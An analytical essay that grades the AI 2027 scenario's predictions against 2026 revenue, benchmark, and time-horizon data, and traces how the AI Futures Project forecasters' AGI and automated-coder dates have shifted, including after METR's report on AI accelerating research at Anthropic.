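*AI 2027* also gives figures for the end of 2026, and actual results have exceeded some of them. In the story, the leading company's annualised revenue reaches $55 billion. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had reached $81 billion by November, though the company warned in its filing that growth might slow sharply.

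Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate, so it can be much higher than actual revenue when a company is growing fast. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) gives actual revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter, or $68 billion annualised. Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share* gives $33.24 billion for the first nine months. Even if revenue continued at the $81 billion rate in the last quarter, the total for 2026 would be only about $53 billion. Someone who compared that total with the story's $55 billion would wrongly conclude that reality was slightly behind the story.

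*AI 2027* has the leading company worth $2.5 trillion by the end of 2026, but Anthropic was valued at a little over $1.4 trillion at its stock market launch in November. The fictional company is worth about 45 times its annualised revenue and Anthropic about 17 times. Investors would presumably pay more for Anthropic if they expected the events that the scenario describes for 2027.

AI's help with research was one of the worst categories in February, but it may no longer be far behind the story. In the story, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. That is close to METR's rough November estimate that AI had doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, although METR's estimate covers AI progress as a whole, which also depends on chips, and the story's number covers only software research.

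Time horizons are the hardest to compare. The timelines model published with *AI 2027* implies an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. The team's newer model, adjusted to give the same dates, implies about one working year. That is about 17 times as long, so AI systems could meet the first target on schedule and still be far short of the second.

Kinniment and colleagues reported a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours for public models in November, so the models' 80% horizon must be shorter. Getting from 27 hours to 120 takes just over two doublings, or almost nine months at the four-month doubling time in METR's earlier data. On this evidence, public models are at least that far behind even the easier target. They had been on pace in February, but the forecasting model's curve gets much steeper during 2026.

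METR had also switched to harder tasks, and its results cover public models, while *AI 2027* follows a company's internal models. Both differences could make AI look further behind the scenario than it is.

### How much a time horizon can prove

A time horizon can also be wrong because of how METR measures the time people take on tasks. Several people may fail at a task before one succeeds, and METR sometimes has to guess how long a task takes. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error as large as the difference between one person and another would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, which could turn 27 hours into 12 or 62, both well short of 120.

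Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another difficulty using data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore requires much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. When *AI 2027* came out, the best 80% horizon was 15 minutes, so the first doubling afterwards was probably easier than the later ones, and an early measurement of the pace would have been too optimistic.

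A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that AI can do any two hours of a programmer's work. METR's guide, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that the tasks are self-contained and that the times are closer to those of a new employee or freelancer than to those of someone who knows the project. The best models are also weaker at tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. For instance, they did worse than people when METR asked them to score philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America.

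In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and the prediction already seemed too low to Cotra, who wrote a post titled *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026). The March measurement was imprecise, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. In November METR's figure was 27 hours, very close to the January prediction, but it was measured on harder tasks, so it is unclear from the published numbers whether the prediction was accurate or too cautious.

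### What outside graders found

An independent project by someone who works on AI adoption in Hamburg has followed 53 predictions from *AI 2027*. In April 2026 the *AI 2027 tracker* had these results:

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The first three rows add up to 27, or 51% of the total. Leaving out the nine that nobody can test yet raises the share to 61%, and also leaving out the "emerging" ones raises it to 87%. The tracker isn't fully independent of the official gradings either, because its author uses them as a reference point. AI agents collect the evidence, and the author approves each change of status.

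The author noticed that predictions about security and government were coming true earlier than those about capabilities. The main example was Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown software flaws by itself in April 2026. The tracker compares this with Agent-2, which the story introduces in January 2027, so it counts the event as about nine months early. But the story's late-2025 chapter describes Agent-1 as a good hacker because of its training in coding. Mythos is several months late if compared with that passage instead.

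In its *AI 2027 Update* (2026), FutureSearch, which had made its own forecasts for *AI 2027*, compared Mythos with both passages and found other parallels with events. The Pentagon signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025, much as it does with OpenBrain in the story. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused some of the Pentagon's demands, the Defense Secretary declared the company a supply chain risk, although a judge blocked the decision. FutureSearch compared this with a passage about May 2027 in which OpenBrain sidelines employees who sympathise with AI safety.

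That comparison is loose, because one case involves a company removing some of its staff and the other involves a government trying to exclude a whole company. In both, people treat concern about safety as disloyalty, but many other possible events would also fit that description. The Pentagon also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, as the story's government does, but to make Anthropic remove safeguards rather than to combine companies' chips. The update acknowledges that a story is hard to score because nobody can count how many details were right. It also reports almost no sign of the major role that the story gives to China.

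Another reader's check, *Checking in on AI-2027*, put reality about a month behind the scenario in the autumn of 2025, after six months had passed. At a pace of 65%, reality would have covered 3.9 months of the story by then and would be about two months behind. The two graders therefore disagreed by only about a month, but they would be much further apart by 2027 if the difference in pace lasted.

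Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay from June 2024, also predicts AGI by 2027, but it makes an argument rather than telling a month-by-month story. Two years later, an outside grader checked eight of its claims and found three on track: the abilities of the best models, progress in computing and algorithms, and the enormous investment. One was wrong, two were still open, and two were about events too far off to grade.

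The wrong prediction was that freely downloadable models would fade away while American companies kept a lasting advantage. By mid-2026, Chinese open models were about three to six months behind the best models. The grader conceded that the verdict depends on how the prediction is read, since the best models did remain private. But Aschenbrenner's advice to treat AI models as state secrets makes sense only if rivals can't soon get something nearly as good, so the broader reading, which also counts models close to the best, seems fairer.

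The grader also named in advance what would change each verdict. For example, the claim about open models would go back to "open" if they fell more than 18 months behind for two generations in a row. This makes it harder to adjust the standard later. Later events have already weakened one judgement. The grader thought AI revenue was well behind Aschenbrenner's figure of about $100 billion a year when Anthropic was reportedly earning at a rate of about $20 billion. By November that rate had quadrupled.

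### A survey of 421 forecasters

A survey by AI Digest, a group that explains AI trends, asked people at the end of 2024 and in early 2025 what would happen by the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers. Most of the 421 forecasters had some experience in AI, and half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. These were their median forecasts:

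| Question | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (basic computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
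| Americans naming technology as the top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on most of the tests, but their forecasts were far too low for revenue and too high for public concern. Their starting figure for revenue was outdated, because the three companies were already earning at an annual rate of at least $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. This explains only part of the error, since many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

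They also gave probabilities for whether OpenAI would raise its official risk levels. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for AI autonomy and 30% for biological and similar weapons, and all three levels rose. On the Brier scale from 0 to 2, these forecasts average 0.52, slightly worse than the 0.50 from answering 50% every time. The forecasts of test scores did better, though three questions are too few to conclude much from the difference.

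The survey also shows that one year's results are weak evidence about longer forecasts. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher test scores than those who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Some people who expect AGI to take decades also expect test scores to rise quickly but doubt that high scores will turn into useful work, so a year of good scores can't show that they are wrong.

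*AI 2027* had some of the same successes and failures as the survey. It also overestimated SWE-bench scores and public concern, and slightly underestimated revenue. This suggests that some of its errors came from beliefs common among people interested in AI rather than from the story format.

### What one scenario can prove about its authors

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario, and they chose what to count, how to average it and which predictions to drop. They published their figures in a spreadsheet so that others could redo the calculation, and in February they preferred the lower average. Still, grades from outsiders who chose their own list of predictions before looking at the results would be better evidence of how good the scenario is.

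Easy or vague predictions can make any record look better. *AI 2027* describes companies writing documents to guide their models' behaviour. When its authors graded that passage, they admitted it was already true at publication. One reader of the February grading complained that the authors had given themselves credit for predicting "frequently" updated models, when "frequently" could mean every day or every few months.

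Many of the predictions also depend on one another. If investors put more money into AI, companies can buy more chips, train better models and earn more revenue. A single good guess about investment would therefore make a scenario right about all of these.

If well-calibrated forecasters give 15 independent predictions a 70% chance each, between 7 and 14 will usually come true. If only half of the forecasters' 70% predictions tend to come true, the expected number is 7 or 8, which is within the same range. Fifteen predictions are therefore barely enough to tell good calibration from bad, and when about half of them concern computing power, they are not fully independent and in effect count as fewer than 15.

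*AI 2027* also gives no separate probability for most of its predictions. Someone could have written the same text whether they gave the story's dates a 5% or a 40% chance. Scott Alexander suggested reading it as faster than about 80% of the futures its authors thought possible. On that reading, they should have expected events to be slower than the story, so progress at 75% of the story's pace doesn't count against them, or much in their favour.

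The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has a longer record. It makes about ten predictions each year and grades them the next. Of the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025, it counted 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. This record is also self-graded, but it covers eight separate years, so one lucky guess about investment can't account for most of the successes. It would measure calibration too if each prediction had a probability.

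Kokotajlo has now written two scenarios that followed events fairly well for at least their first year, which is better evidence than one. But *What 2026 looks like* became famous partly because it turned out well. Many people wrote future histories for the AI Impacts workshop in 2021, and with enough scenarios, one will probably look prescient. A fair test would therefore also grade the forgotten ones.

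Collier asked how much the success of the first scenario should increase someone's trust in the second. Kokotajlo answered "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". The 2021 story looked further ahead in years, but *AI 2027* covers more technological change. The 2021 story follows AI from predicting text to writing it, then to reasoning and acting as an agent. *AI 2027* goes on to huge teams of agents, models that never stop learning, entirely new designs and an intelligence explosion. AI takes over most of the research in the 2027 chapters, and all the grades so far cover chapters set before then.

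## How the forecasters' own dates have moved, 2018 to 2026

The *AI 2027* team has revised its own dates many times. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland collected the two main forecasters' medians for AGI, in the sense of TED-AI:

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Unknown |
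| Early 2020 | 2050 | Unknown |
| November 2020 | 2030 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo's first two figures are reconstructions. In 2018 he gave human-level machine intelligence a 30% chance by 2040 on Metaculus, a forecasting website, and Lifland guessed that his median was about 2070. If the chance were the same every year, the median would be about 2061. Kokotajlo also forecast different events. His November 2020 forecast was for a "point of no return", and one from 2023 was for the automation of 99% of remote jobs. These differences make the individual steps less exact than they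 look, but they can't explain a fall from 2070 to 2027.

Kokotajlo's record gives few reasons for the early moves. The drop to 2027 came in December 2022, when he was working at OpenAI. Lifland's record gives more reasons. In 2021 Lifland discounted short timelines, suspecting that people who already believed in them were the ones who went into AI safety. Then language models did far better than Lifland had expected on MATH and MMLU, tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and the median fell by ten years. Lifland no longer remembers exactly why it later fell to 2038 and then 2035, but thinks that GPT-4 probably contributed to the first move and being around people with shorter timelines to the second. Those people's views are weak evidence, since they may all be relying on one another.

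Around the start of 2025, work on the timelines model moved the two forecasters' dates in opposite directions. Early versions of the model gave dates sooner than Lifland had expected, so Lifland's median moved from 2035 to 2032. Kokotajlo found the model's list of gaps between benchmarks and real work convincing and moved from 2027 to 2028. Their dates were eight years apart in mid-2024 and three years apart when *AI 2027* came out.

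Both then moved their dates later. Lifland moved mainly because of corrections to the model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. Kokotajlo moved to the end of 2029 after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. That month, Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that if progress in 2025 had been very fast, the 50% time horizon might have reached eight hours by August. Progress had sped up, with time horizons doubling about every 135 days compared with 185 in 2024, but there had been no very large jump. Greenblatt now thought that full automation of AI research before 2028 would require a breakthrough in most cases.

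### The delay in the newspapers

Several newspapers reported around January 2026 that the *AI 2027* forecast had moved to later dates. They were right about the direction, but most of them measured the change using figures that aren't comparable.

Kokotajlo had considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI (his mode), but it was not the median forecast of anyone on the team. His own median was 2028, and Astral Codex Ten put the other members' medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Kokotajlo's new median is December 2030, about two and a half years later than his old one. The *Washington Post* compared the new median with his old mode instead, which makes the delay about three and a half years.

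The *Guardian* and others used a third statistic, the date the new model gives when every input is set to its median. This can differ from the median of the full simulation, where the inputs vary. The model's website also showed results for Lifland's inputs by default, and the articles presented them as Kokotajlo's view. For the superhuman coder, that approach compares March 2027 in the story with December 2031, so part of the apparent delay is a disagreement between Kokotajlo and Lifland. The AI Futures Project admitted that it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently, and changed the website's default.

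### Earlier dates in April and August 2026

The delay soon began to reverse. The updates that followed concentrated on the automated coder, which should arrive before AGI, so their dates can't be compared directly with those in the first table:

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
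| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explained that AI had improved at long coding tasks faster than the team expected. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to four. He was also impressed enough by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to lower, from three years to one, the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder needs. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at the new pace. The medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

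The August changes were smaller. Kokotajlo and Lifland disagreed much more about how late automation might come than their medians showed. Kokotajlo's 80% range ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070.

The condition that nobody slows AI down was also partly new in August. Lifland and colleagues explain that the team's earlier notes had implied its forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but some members had been assuming there would be none. Some of the change since January may therefore come from this change in definition.

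### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The largest revision followed a report that METR published on 5 November. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8.

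Models that Anthropic had not released affected this result. Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress had jumped once, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept the same pace.

The figure also depends on the method used to analyse the scores. Other methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and an analysis that included every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

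METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup, though *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from these numbers that AI was progressing about 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Rough arithmetic gives the same answer, since 1.9 is an extra speed of 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. But starting from 1.4 instead of 1.9 gives only about 1.3. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, so the lower estimate would hardly be a surprise.

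The factor of 1.7 applies to AI progress as a whole, not just to the researchers' productivity, so it is larger than it sounds. *AI 2027* reaches this level about five months later, in the spring of 2027. In August the team had judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, so on this one measure events went from behind the scenario to ahead of it.

### The November forecasts

The new dates are mainly for the superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone than the automated coder. In August, Kokotajlo gave the superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November, all the forecasters who contributed to the update thought it would probably arrive in 2027. Lifland's August median for the automated coder, the easier milestone, was January 2030, so his forecast moved more than two years earlier in three months. The team also gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of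 arriving before 2028.

They used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend researchers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how far it has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Keep only the simulations in which AI's speed-up is 1.7 by November 2026 | February 2027 |

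The last method gives the earliest date but relies on a small share of the simulations. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November, so the filter throws away over 96% of the simulations. If the speed-up was unexpected because the model is wrong, the few that remain may be wrong about 2027 too. The team looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion.

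The biggest reason for the change was METR's heavily redacted report. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers. Even full publication might not settle the question, because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The other methods are only a partial check, since the figures on automated research tasks also come from Anthropic.

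Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is more independent. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. This supports METR's finding that progress has sped up, but not its guess about the cause.

A deliberate slowdown would make all these dates too early. A panel of forecasters gave a 19% chance that deliberate pacing will delay TED-AI by a year or more. Oscar calculated in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* that allowing for the panel's views makes the team's median for TED-AI seven to nine months later. The calculation treats a slowdown as equally likely however fast AI advances, but a frightening advance might persuade governments to act.

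### Forecasters who expect a longer wait

These dates are still far earlier than other experts'. The median answers from the LEAP panel in spring 2026 implied only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Some people who follow the subject closely and accept much of METR's report also expect a longer wait than the *AI 2027* team does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%.

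Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but then had doubts. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's report concerns only the automation of AI research. People with long timelines often doubt the next step, from an AI that can do AI research to one that matches top experts at everything, because it may require data that is slow to collect. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, similarly treats the report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow.

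Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration. METR ruled out training compute as the main cause, but not the computing power that researchers use for experiments. A company has good reason to give its researchers more computing power as they become more productive. If Anthropic used twice as much as its past trend implied, that alone would make progress about 1.24 times as fast. Dividing 1.9 by 1.24 leaves a factor of about 1.5 for AI and everything else, so AI's contribution would be smaller but not zero.

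AI companies' staff may greatly overstate how much AI helps them. In informal polls at Anthropic, their estimates reached a factor of 12. Tadepalli calculates that even a factor of 7 would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's staff, which implies a factor of about 1.3. That estimate is probably too low, because OpenAI asked them to compare its best AI with an older model, GPT-5.2, rather than with no AI.

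In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the novelist and technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses a different kind of internal data, the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google. The task lengths in *AI 2027* are more than 100 times as long. This gap is a serious problem for forecasts based on time horizons, but less so for METR's estimate, because researchers could work much faster by handing AI many short tasks.

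The recent record supports shorter timelines, though. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

### What a change of mind shows about calibration

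If forecasters know that next month's evidence will raise their probability from 50% to 70%, they should already say 70%. A well-calibrated forecaster's probabilities can change a lot, but nobody should be able to predict which way they will move on average.

Median dates don't follow this rule, so forecasters who always push theirs back a little may still be perfectly calibrated. Suppose an invention has a 10% chance of arriving each year. The median wait is about 6.6 years, and if a year passes without the invention, it is still 6.6 years, so the median date has moved a year later. This will happen nine times out of ten. The chance of arrival within ten years of the original forecast does follow the rule. It starts at 65%, then falls to 61% if the invention doesn't arrive in the first year or jumps to 100% if it does. The average of those outcomes, weighted by their chances, is still 65%.

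That drift can't explain the moves here, which were much larger and often towards earlier dates. Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of this would be about 3%. A forecaster who reacts too weakly to each piece of evidence and has to catch up later would produce such a run. But the moves weren't independent, because the same unexpectedly fast progress was behind several of them. Both forecasters then pushed their dates back in 2025 and moved them earlier again in 2026, so assuming that the latest direction would continue would not have given reliable predictions.

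Mowshowitz thinks that many of the November revisions were overdue. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. Anyone who found that credible should have revised their dates then. Tadepalli suspects the opposite mistake and calls people's recent updates "suspiciously asymmetric". If forecasters react strongly to signs of fast progress and weakly to signs of slow progress, their next revision becomes predictable, which should not happen if they are well calibrated.

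Kokotajlo's model gave the November speed-up a 4% probability, which tests the model more directly than any change in a median. If METR's estimate is right, a forecaster who had given that outcome 20% deserves five times as much credit as the model. But events that well-calibrated forecasters put at 4% should still happen about once in 25 times, and the true speed-up may be nearer 1.3. Later tests would be clearer if the team gave a probability for the same event, such as a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, in every update instead of changing milestones and reporting mostly medians.
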